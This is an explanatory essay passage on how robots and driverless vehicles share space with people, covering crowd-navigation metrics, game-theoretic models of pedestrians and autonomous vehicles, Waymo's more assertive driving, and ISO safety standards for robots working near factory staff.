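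The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label 4,851 training examples, then trained a much smaller model on those labels because GPT-4o was too slow. They staged four scenes: someone on a ladder cleaning a glass wall, two people talking as they walked, a photo session, and a queue at a vending machine. Fang's robot never entered the areas the researchers had marked as off limits. It passed the ladder in 28.5 seconds, while five other systems took between 29.1 and 54.6 seconds and all entered the area where the cleaner might fall. In the scene with the two people talking, Fang's robot took 28.5 seconds and the fastest other system took 38.3.

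Fang's considerate robot was also the fastest here, partly because the competing systems performed badly. AttnGraph, which had done fairly well in Soualhi's simulated crowds, hit the ladder in one scene and failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds in the other three. A system that neither crashed nor got stuck might have beaten Fang's robot by cutting through the conversation, so there may still be a trade-off between time and comfort.

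Each system had only three trials per scene, with people in planned positions, and the researchers decided what counted as good manners. The model ran on a powerful external server. Because the model processes one image at a time, it can miss the end of a long queue outside the picture. Fang and colleagues showed that prediction matters, though it cannot prevent freezing by itself. When the software predicted 2.4 seconds ahead, 8.9 per cent of its candidate routes cut through a group, compared with 39.2 per cent without prediction.

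Researchers are developing smaller models because a robot cannot wait several seconds for advice about someone walking towards it. In *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) tuned a small vision-language model with reinforcement learning. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained on relatively few examples chose socially appropriate actions more accurately than GPT-4o and Claude did without special training. Accuracy here means agreement with human annotators, so the result does not show whether a robot using the model would leave people undisturbed.

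### What the metrics miss

These results are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as too close. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, suggest 1.2 m, and *FLUX* (2026) uses the same limit. Sharma and How use 0.5 m, as does *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026). Soualhi and colleagues put the edge of the personal zone at 0.45 m, which is where Hall's intimate zone ends, and Fang and colleagues count only time within 0.25 m. A robot that passed everyone at 0.6 m would break the 1.2 m limit each time but none of the others.

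Similar metric names can also have opposite meanings. "Social compliance" in *FLUX* is the share of time the robot spends too close to people, so lower is better, while "space compliance" in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* is the share of time it keeps its distance, so higher is better.

Most measures cover only the robot's journey. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the time that the robot and all the people around it take to reach their goals. On that measure, a robot that saves itself 5 seconds by making ten people wait 1 second each does worse, because the total rises by 5 seconds.

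*A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024) compared how people walked with and without a robot in the room. One version of the robot drove in a straight line at a constant speed, and two others anticipated collisions and steered to avoid them. The researchers expected the anticipating robots to disturb people less, but found no significant differences between the three in people's speed, travel time, path or safety. With only six participants, the study could easily have missed a difference. The robot was also just 42 cm tall and moved at no more than 0.5 m/s, so people could step around it so easily that its steering hardly mattered.

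Crossing time and closest distance don't show whether the robot or the person did the avoiding. Suppose the robot in the hall takes the direct route and spends its 4 seconds near a person. It might slow down and curve around them, or drive straight on while they jump aside. Both crossings could take 10 seconds and have the same closest distance. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) designed two measures to distinguish these cases.

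They first calculate how close the robot and the person would pass if both kept their current speed and direction. From this distance $d$ and the radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the two bodies, they get the conflict potential:

$$CP = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

The conflict score is 1 when two parties are on a direct collision course and 0 when they will just miss each other. A time factor gives the conflict more weight as their closest encounter approaches, starting 12 seconds before it. Each time one of them turns or changes speed, the calculation measures how much this reduced or increased the conflict. Responsibility is the share of the total conflict that each party removed, and Engagement is the share that each party added. Any conflict that neither party removed, as when the two collide, is attributed to time.

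Probst and colleagues tested three simulated robots in a simulated crowd of 20 people in a 10 m square. A robot that ignored everyone had a median Responsibility of zero, and people did about 99 per cent of the collision avoidance. A robot that reacted only to obstacles within 1 m scored about 3 per cent. It did avoid people when a collision was imminent, but by then they had usually moved out of its way. A robot that used the same avoidance rules as the simulated people scored about 33 per cent.

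Engagement shows when avoiding one person creates a conflict with another. In one simulation, a robot met two people walking towards it and drove between them. It removed only 25 per cent of its conflict with the second person, and caused 56 per cent of that conflict by swerving away from the first. When it instead passed both people by going around the outside of the first, it had no conflict with the second.

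These measures would add a great deal to the cafeteria results. A planner that relies on cooperation can get through a crowd by sharing the work of avoiding collisions fairly or by leaving most of it to the diners, and the number of safe runs could be the same either way. In Goyal's hallway experiment, people did most of the avoiding even with the most helpful robot.

A higher Responsibility is not always better. Someone walking ahead of a robot cannot be expected to dodge it, so the robot should do all the work of avoiding a collision when it overtakes. If two people meet head-on, an even split seems fair. A robot that always did all the work would be slow, and people might learn to take advantage of it. Probst and colleagues stress that the numbers are not moral judgements by themselves, and plan to compare them with recordings of how people share the work among themselves. So far they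 have tested the measures only in simulation.

The measures also undervalue foresight. A robot that chose the 25-second detour from the start would never be on a collision course, so it would have no conflict to resolve and would earn no Responsibility. When both parties give way, the time factor gives less credit to the one who moves early. Probst and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but they also suggest using the measures as training targets. A robot rewarded for Responsibility as now defined might learn to wait and swerve at the last moment, which would probably alarm people more than an early change of course.

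## A vehicle that always gives way at a crossing

A pedestrian who knows that a driverless vehicle will always stop can step out in front of it at any time. If everyone did so on a busy street, the vehicle might hardly move. It would be stuck like the robot in the crowded hall, but because people know it will stop. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* argues that where such vehicles have room to brake, pedestrians "can cross with impunity", because they know the car isn't drunk or distracted and will obey the law. Some researchers conclude that a vehicle needs a way to make people hesitate.

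### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two parties approach the same spot, and each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. As an illustration, suppose that yielding costs either party 1 unit of delay, going while the other yields costs nothing, and a crash costs each of them $C$:

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | Each loses 1 | Pedestrian loses 1, vehicle 0 |
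| **Pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian loses 0, vehicle 1 | Each loses $C$ |

If the vehicle goes with probability $q$, the pedestrian loses $qC$ on average by going and always loses 1 by yielding. These losses are equal when $q = 1/C$. The same holds for the vehicle, so there is an equilibrium in which each goes with probability $1/C$ and neither gains by changing only its own behaviour. If $C$ is 100, each goes 1 per cent of the time and they crash once in 10,000 encounters. If $C$ is 5, each goes 20 per cent of the time and they crash once in 25.

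Suppose the vehicle is certain to stop. The pedestrian loses nothing by going, so a pedestrian who cares only about these losses always goes, and the vehicle loses 1 every time. To make that pedestrian wait, the vehicle would have to go slightly more often than $1/C$. It has to go more often when the penalty is milder. If the penalty is smaller than the loss from waiting, the vehicle can't make the pedestrian wait, because the pedestrian would rather take the penalty.

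Both parties do poorly at the equilibrium. Each loses 1 on average, the same as if it always yielded, and when $C$ is 100, both yield in 98 per cent of encounters and are left waiting for each other. If a rule gave each party priority half the time, each would lose only 0.5 on average, and there would be no crashes.

How much a vehicle loses by always yielding depends on how many people are crossing. Suppose people arrive at random, all of them take priority, and the vehicle needs a gap of $\tau = 6$ seconds to get through. If $\lambda$ people arrive per second, its average wait is

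$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda\tau} - 1}{\lambda} - \tau.$$

| One person arrives every | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.6 minutes |

At most crossings, a vehicle could let everyone go first and lose very little. The argument for a deterrent applies only to the busiest crossings, where a considerate human driver would also get stuck.

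### Playing one step at a time

Real encounters take several seconds, and each party can watch the other. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, therefore turned the game into a series of turns, which they call sequential chicken. The model divides each path into squares. On every turn, both parties choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one crosses first. If they make the same choice, they are still level but closer together, and they play again.

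The software finds the best strategy by working backwards from the collision point:

$$v_{y,x} = v\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

$y$ and $x$ are the numbers of squares the vehicle and the pedestrian still have to cover, and $v_{y,x}$ is the payoff each can expect from that position if both play as well as possible. The four entries correspond to the positions they could reach on the next turn. Both always move forward, so the calculation ends either with someone safely across or with a crash.

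*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains that each party's chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. One of them therefore nearly always yields before they meet, but this is never certain. Fox and Camara's group concluded that if the two sides can signal only through their positions, the best play for both must include some chance of a collision. If the vehicle removes that chance, the pedestrian has no reason to yield.

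The group's accounts differ on what happens when the pedestrian has more to lose than the vehicle. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, a review of the group's work, Camara and Fox (2022) say that the weaker party yields more often, so buying a heavy car could be a rational way to get through traffic. Soni and Fox say that the pedestrian yields as often as before and the vehicle yields less. In the simple game, the vehicle goes with a probability of 1 divided by the pedestrian's loss from a crash, so, oddly, it goes less often against someone with more to lose. This happens because in equilibrium each party behaves in whatever way keeps the other undecided. Real drivers and pedestrians probably don't choose that way, so the equilibrium is a doubtful guide to encounters between a pedestrian and a car.

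### Discomfort as a substitute for danger

Camara and Fox warn that if programmers deliberately allowed fatal collisions, the law might treat the deaths as premeditated killing. They suggest using a mild, frequent penalty instead of a rare, fatal one. They mention sounding a horn and spraying water, among other options, but chose to study invasion of personal space. In theory, a vehicle that comes uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it would give them a reason to let it pass.

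Camara and Fox (2020), in *Space Invaders*, estimated this discomfort from existing recordings of pedestrians and human-driven cars. One set contained 58 encounters staged with actors, and they selected 48 real encounters at a German crosswalk from another. They assumed that a pedestrian crosses if the time saved outweighs the discomfort of being near the car, and looked for the curve that best predicted who crossed. In both sets it was a hyperbola, $U = a_0/X$, where $X$ is the distance to the car and $a_0$ sets the scale, so halving the distance doubles the discomfort.

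The recordings show only whether people crossed or stopped. Someone who lets a car pass may dislike having it close or may fear being hit, and the curve combines the two. The proposal works only if closeness would still deter people who were sure the vehicle would not hit them, and the curve cannot show that.

Camara and Fox also divided the space in front of a vehicle into three zones, according to who can still prevent a collision. In the crash zone, nobody can. It extends as far as the vehicle travels while its driver reacts and brakes:

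$$d_{\text{crash}} = v\,t_{\text{driver}} + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

In the escape zone, the pedestrian has time to cross before the vehicle arrives. It begins at

$$d_{\text{escape}} = v\,t_{\text{ped}} + \frac{w\,v}{v_{\text{ped}}}.$$

The trust zone lies between them. In it, the vehicle can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way, so the pedestrian's safety depends on the vehicle. In these formulas, $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_{\text{ped}}$ is the pedestrian's speed, $w$ is the width the pedestrian must cross, $\mu$ is the grip of the tyres and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The two $t$ terms are reaction times.

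For a vehicle moving at walking pace, 1.1 m/s, the formulas give boundaries of 1.16 m and 3.65 m. These are very close to the outer edges of Hall's personal and social zones (1.2 m and 3.6 m), and Camara and Fox suggest that the boundaries explain why Hall found those distances. The match depends on values Camara and Fox chose, including a 2 m wide road and a pedestrian reaction time of 1.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 1 second, the outer boundary would be 3.1 m. In the recordings, the distances at which people always stopped or always crossed were well beyond the predicted boundaries. For the real crossings, the formulas predicted a trust zone of 6 to 17 m, but people's behaviour indicated one of 10 to 31 m.

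The formulas also show why it is difficult to use personal space as a deterrent. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the crash zone is 6.3 m long, so a car that came within 1.2 m of someone in its path could not stop in time if they stumbled. Even if a computer reacted in 0.2 seconds, the car would have to be travelling below about 12 km/h to stop within 1.2 m. A car at normal city speeds therefore could not make people uncomfortable without endangering them, though a slow delivery vehicle might.

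### What people did in the experiments

Camara and Fox's group first had people play sequential chicken as a board game, then used a laser scanner to track pairs of people walking towards each other. The walkers mostly followed the model, though 11 per cent of their actions departed from the best play. But they behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. Camara and Fox think the walkers treated the task as a competition because they knew they were safe in a laboratory.

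The researchers then moved to virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit people harmlessly. Participants cared far more about avoiding a collision, and the review describes its value as close to infinite compared with time. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Merat, Camara and colleagues, 2019) gives a much lower figure for one of these experiments, in which avoiding a collision was worth about 8 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, that is 0.16 seconds, less than in the laboratory. The estimates vary too much with the method for a designer to work out how strong a deterrent would need to be.

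Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle, a converted mobility scooter large enough to carry one person. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. A safety passenger could cut the power at any moment. The vehicle followed the sequential chicken strategy, but on its own it could only slow to half speed, not stop.

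The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of the contested moments and the vehicle in 43 per cent. This split is weak evidence of what would happen on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and farther away after each one they lost. The timing of people's decisions is more informative. Hardly anyone had yielded 4 m from the collision point, and almost everyone had by the time they reached it, which was close to the model's prediction.

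The model fitted best when a collision counted as being as bad as a 3-second delay, as it had with the pairs of walkers. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been protecting their personal space, or may have relied on the safety passenger to step in. Three people did make the passenger stop the vehicle, and all three said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger.

If the 3-second figure does measure discomfort, it counts against the proposal, because waiting for a car to pass can easily take longer than that, and a penalty smaller than the wait would not deter anyone. The experiment also had no group that met a vehicle known always to stop, so it could not show whether people would exploit one or whether a more assertive vehicle would get through faster.

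### Do pedestrians take advantage?

Camara and Fox cite trials of driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, where people deliberately stepped in front of the vehicles several times a day because they knew the buses would stop. These people were exploiting the buses' caution, but far too rarely to keep a bus from making progress.

People can take advantage of a vehicle only if they know it will stop. Most participants in one of the virtual-reality studies did not expect the car to stop (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2020). That could change with experience. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that alarms tourists, because they know how local drivers behave. In Thomas's doorway experiment, five people who had always given way to the robot stopped doing so once they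 learned how it worked.

But the same experiment suggests that many people will take turns with a machine even when they don't have to. The game leaves out their reasons, such as not wanting to be rude to the passengers or to risk their lives by trusting a sensor. So the premise is partly right. Some people exploit cautious vehicles, and more may do so as the vehicles become familiar, but no trial has shown all the pedestrians on a street doing it all day.

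### People the deterrent would hurt

A threat changes the behaviour only of people who know about it. If the deterrent worked perfectly, everyone who understood it would wait, and the vehicle would crowd only people who had not noticed it or could not react in time, such as a child chasing a ball, a blind person or someone looking at a phone. None of them is trying to exploit the vehicle, so making them uncomfortable would achieve nothing.

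A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how little a threat can do in such cases. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a child stepped into the street from behind a parked SUV during the morning drop-off. A driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says its model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car's low speed and its braking limited the harm. A reputation for assertiveness could not have helped, because the SUV hid the road.

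People who walk slowly would also be affected more. In Camara and Fox's formula, someone who walks at 1.1 m/s can safely cross ahead of a car doing 5 m/s if it is at least 16.6 m away. Someone who walks at 0.5 m/s, a pace more typical of a person with a walking frame, needs the car to be at least 27.5 m away. The slower walker therefore depends on the vehicle giving way over a much longer distance and is less able to get out of its way.

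Camara and Fox recognise that deliberately making pedestrians uncomfortable may be unethical or illegal in some places, and report that the UK Law Commission considered their model in its work on autonomous vehicles. They defend the model by arguing that overcautious vehicles harm their passengers by delaying them, and that human drivers already threaten pedestrians, in many cases hitting them. Streets would be safer, they argue, if those drivers were replaced by vehicles that come close to pedestrians without hitting them.

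The comparison with an aggressive driver is fair, but most people would also want aggressive drivers to stop. Their model gives every pedestrian the same preferences, and the review warns that tailoring the vehicle's behaviour to age or sex could conflict with equality law. Until a vehicle can reliably tell a person who is ignoring it from one who hasn't seen it, it should not deliberately make anyone uncomfortable.

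### Waiting, signalling and rules

The case for a deterrent is strongest if a vehicle has no other way to get through. But the 2018 result applies only when position is the only signal of intent, and Fox and Camara's group proposed adding other signals to make collisions less likely. A vehicle could slow down early to show that it is yielding, or creep forward from a distance at which it can easily stop to show that it is waiting to go through. Creeping forward works by informing people, so the vehicle doesn't have to come close enough to upset them, although the movement may look like intimidation.

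A signal can settle who goes first between people willing to take turns, but it won't stop someone who knows the vehicle will brake anyway. If only a few people act this way, the vehicle can wait for them, as the table of waiting times suggests. At a crossing where someone arrives every second, a traffic light would work better than any threat, because it gives both sides a turn and shows whose turn it is.

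Rules also need some enforcement, or pedestrians will ignore the light for the same reason they ignored the vehicle. Camara and Fox mention that Shenzhen, China, has reportedly tried using face recognition to identify jaywalkers and send them fines. This too is a deterrent, and an intrusive one, but a public authority can publish its rules and hear appeals, whereas a company whose cars crowd pedestrians would be penalising them for its own benefit.

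### Robotaxis made more assertive

Waymo has already made its cars less willing to give way. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* cited a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that assertive driving makes a car "more predictable" because it does what people expect of other drivers. Waymo also wanted to shorten journeys, and said its data showed the change had made the cars safer.

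By December, Waymo was describing its aim as "confidently assertive" driving. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said this had been necessary for expanding the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). One regular passenger had previously avoided taking a Waymo downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

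Waymo's managers complained about delay and disruption, which is a different reason from the one in the game of chicken, and someone who double-parks isn't exploiting anybody. The changes at crosswalks don't work as a deterrent either. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian Bindley interviewed, had just walked past the front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate, and was "taken off guard". He had already crossed its path, so accelerating could not have been meant to make him yield, and it saved a second or two but startled him.

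Margines's point about predictability has some support. An article in *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* describes simulations in which differences between driverless and human-driven cars could lead to more crashes on shared roads. For instance, a pedestrian who is used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might try it with a human driver who is texting. But a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour at once. Someone who has learned that Waymos wait until everyone is clear will find the new behaviour less predictable, at least for a while, even if it is closer to what a human driver would do.

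Several incidents followed the change, although none of the reports shows that it caused them. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, and another Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat the next month. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in which Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses. A Texas district asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times (McCarthy, 2025, *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents*). Waymo recalled the software (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who has studied the cases, told KQED that the Waymos were not entirely at fault in all of them.

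In June 2026, Maxwell, in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. An earlier article, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. He recorded them months before the reports of more assertive driving, so even the earlier cars were not the perfectly yielding vehicles that the theory describes.

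The cars also still get stuck, and assertive driving does not help a car that cannot interpret its surroundings. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, as more than 100,000 people tried to go home. Some drivers spent over three hours behind them. Crowds on foot may have contributed, but Waymos had also blocked streets during a power cut the previous December.

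Waymo's crash figures are reassuring. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, after its cars had become more assertive. It judged that the company probably could not have prevented most of them. Waymo estimates that up to the end of 2025, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. By September 2026, it was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes of all kinds, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

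These figures compare Waymos with human drivers, so they cannot show whether the more assertive cars are safer than the earlier ones. They also leave out encounters like Schreiber's, in which nobody is hurt. To find out whether the faster journeys make crossing worse for pedestrians, regulators could ask how often a car starts moving while someone is still in the crosswalk, and how often that person then hurries or steps back.

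## Robots and workers in the same factory or warehouse

In a factory, safety engineers decide who gives way before anyone switches the robot on, whereas a vehicle and a pedestrian at a street crossing have to work it out themselves. If a worker comes too near a moving robot arm, the arm has to slow down or stop, regardless of how much production is lost. This minimum distance is a hard constraint, like those in some route planners, but engineers calculate it from how quickly the robot can stop, not from how close people want the robot to be.

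### The separation distance

Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published formulas for it in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, a supplement to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed the specification and put the distance formulas in a binding annex. The formulas are therefore no longer optional for a company that claims to follow the standard.

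Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the distance as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | In the example |
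|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the worker walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far it moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m for all three margins |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the worker's measured position | |
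| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's measured position | |

The total is 1.09 m, so the robot must begin stopping when the worker is about 1.1 m away. The braking distance is 0.15 m because an arm that slows steadily from 1 m/s averages 0.5 m/s over the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop.

More than half of the total comes from the worker's walking. The specification sets walking speed at a constant 1.6 m/s, but a system that measures the worker's speed may use that instead. If the worker were certain to stand still, 0.45 m would be enough. Slowing the robot also shortens the distance, so a slow robot can keep working near someone. At 0.5 m/s, the same brakes stop the arm in 0.15 seconds and the required distance is 0.69 m. At 0.25 m/s, it is 0.51 m.

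*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple way to apply the rule. A laser scanner watches an inner field, where the robot must stop, and an outer field, where it must slow down. Between the two boundaries, $d_0$ and $d_1$, the robot runs at a fraction of its normal speed that depends on the worker's distance $d$:

$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

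If the inner field ends at 1.1 m and the outer field at 2.1 m, the robot slows to half speed when a worker stands 1.6 m away.

### The cost in lost production

Many workplaces do not track people. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, companies typically run the robot at one constant speed, low enough for the worst collision that could happen there. This makes every cycle longer, even when nobody is near.

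A robot that tracks people can also lose working time if it assumes the worst about them. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm moving objects back and forth for just over four hours near a person whose movements they had recorded. The standard controller assumed that the person would keep approaching at a constant speed, and it could only slow or stop the arm. Two new controllers also used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would get if the arm braked. Both could make the arm swerve, but one had to keep it near its planned path.

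| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41 | 100% |
| Predictive, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% |
| Predictive, kept near its path | 789 | 92.9% |

The controller that let the arm swerve freely completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its target points. The one that kept the arm near its path reached more points overall. The freer controller also swung the arm into the operator's part of the workspace, which a worker might like even less than a robot that keeps stopping.

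These lap counts probably exaggerate how much the standard method reduces output. The robot kept near its path averaged 81 per cent of its full speed and the standard robot averaged 15 per cent, about a fivefold difference, but the laps differ by a factor of 19. The paper does not explain the mismatch. When Parma and colleagues tested the path-keeping controller on a real arm, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person when they were already too close, because it could not reverse quickly enough. A larger safety margin would help, as the researchers suggest, but it would reduce the extra output. A recorded person cannot flinch or step back, so the simulation provides no evidence about comfort.

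Some improvements require nothing extra from the worker. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that most sensors cannot distinguish a person from a driverless cart, so the robot arm stops for both. Their thermal cameras detected a person up to 4 m away, which could let the robot keep a shorter distance from machines. They also cite an experiment in which people finished their task more efficiently when they wore gloves that vibrated if their hand was in the robot's planned path.

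### What the rule leaves out

The arm in the example complies with the rule if it lunges at a worker who is standing still 1.1 m away and travels 0.25 m before it stops. It complies even if it does this every twenty seconds all day and the worker jumps each time. The worker is safe but uncomfortable, like the walkers in Neggers's taped corridor.

Under the formula, engineers can even benefit from changes that make people less comfortable. If they fit brakes that stop the arm in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3, the required distance falls from 1.09 m to about 0.78 m. The worker is as well protected as before, but the arm can come 30 cm closer at the same speed.

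Himmelsbach and colleagues note that protecting an operator can include preventing psychological harm from threatening movements. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) explains that most industrial robots already have physical safety features, but they would have to sense more about the person and the situation to avoid causing stress.

The safety standards give less guidance on comfort than on injury. None of the clause titles in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on complete robot installations, mentions comfort or psychological stress, though a clause may deal with stress without naming it in its title. Hartmann and colleagues describe tables of pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body, which apply when a robot is allowed to touch people. These limits address pain and injury, not fear. The standard covers only workplaces that the public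 cannot enter. It also excludes the driving of mobile platforms, which is much of what a warehouse robot does.

A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's wellbeing, concludes that the 2014 edition "does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety". By mid-2026 a replacement covering service robots more generally, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval. ISO's summary of the replacement concentrates on physical contact between people and robots, and the hazards listed in iTeh Standards' outline of the draft are also mostly physical, such as collisions, power failures and extreme temperatures.

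Engineers are still working out how to guarantee a humanoid's stopping distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calculates how far from a humanoid to place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks it. The stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only measure the worst case and allow for it. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 cm to the distance for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. The humanoid might also walk towards the curtain, so the study restricts its route and speed. The calculation does not account for how people feel when a human-sized machine walks towards them.

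### Planning around a co-worker

A robot arm that keeps out of a worker's way can be both faster and more comfortable to work with. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a shared task with an arm that either took the shortest path to its next position or planned its path around the person's predicted next movements.

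| Measure | Result of planning around the person |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 5.57% faster |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9% more |
| Time the person was idle | 2.96% less |
| Time the robot was idle | 17.3% less |
| Distance between them | 15.1% greater |

In questionnaires, people said they felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. Over an eight-hour shift made up entirely of such work, the adaptive robot would save the team about 27 minutes.

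A longer path can save time because a short one is no use when someone's arm is in the way. Suppose the direct movement takes 4 seconds and a path around the worker takes 5. If the worker blocks the direct path half the time, and each blockage costs 3 seconds, the direct path takes 5.5 seconds on average. The longer path is then faster and also keeps the arm farther from the worker. In general, going around saves time if

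$$E < p\,W,$$

where $E$ is the extra time the longer path takes, $p$ is the chance that the worker blocks the direct one, and $W$ is the time lost when that happens. The large fall in the robot's idle time fits this explanation.

The same inequality shows when comfort and speed will not improve together. If the worker blocks the direct path only one time in five, the direct path takes 4.6 seconds on average, and going around takes 0.4 seconds longer. Planning also fails if the robot predicts the worker's movements badly or if the workspace is too cramped for another path. Once the arm is out of the worker's way, moving it farther away may make the worker more comfortable but saves no more time.

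Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) found such a trade-off in an experiment with 18 people. They compared a robot that balanced several aims with one that only kept its distance and one that took the shortest path. The balanced movements took longer. This result differs from Lasota and Shah's, possibly because the person and the robot in this experiment had separate tasks in an overlapping space, so the robot gained less from keeping the person moving.

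Lasota and Shah's comparison is also weak because its baseline, a robot that takes the shortest path regardless of its co-worker, is easy to improve on. The adaptive robot stayed farther away and also waited less, so the results do not show which difference people liked. Keeping the robot farther away does not suit every kind of work. Lasota's thesis, *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration* (2014), describes a safety system that continuously tracks the gap between person and robot so that they can work very close together. Such a system would intervene less often if the robot's planner avoided the worker.

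### Matching the worker's pace

A robot's speed, as well as its distance, matters to workers. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes experiments in which a robot adjusted its speed to its partner during a shared task. In one, matching the robot's speed to the person's reduced stress, as measured by electrocardiogram, and kept production high. In another, a robot that responded to both the worker's stress and pace caused less stress than one that responded to pace alone or one that did not adjust, and productivity stayed good.

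This is plausible when the worker is the slower of the two. If a person needs 20 seconds to fit a part, a robot that delivers one every 15 seconds only builds up a pile. Slowing it to 20 seconds removes the pressure without reducing output. If the robot is the slower partner, each second added to its cycle adds a second to the time per part, and the employer has to decide how much output to give up for the worker's comfort.

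A robot's speed can affect different measures in different ways. The review *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) cites one study in which higher speed increased trust and another in which it raised people's arousal. It also reports that drones were more likely to distract construction workers when they were farther away, because workers were curious about them.

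Robots that adapt to stress could also make work harder. The construction review describes systems that slow the robot when a worker's mental load is high and speed it up when the load is low. A worker who copes well would then be given a faster robot, and the employer would have a record of everyone's heartbeat. Letting workers set a speed limit would remove some of this pressure, and the same review notes that workers prefer to take the lead when they work with robots.

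Planners are beginning to account for strain before work starts. For example, *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) models the mental and physical strain that workers perceive, for use in planning how people and robots build prefabricated parts together. These studies have not yet shown whether a robot that workers find tolerable for an hour is still tolerable after a year of full shifts.

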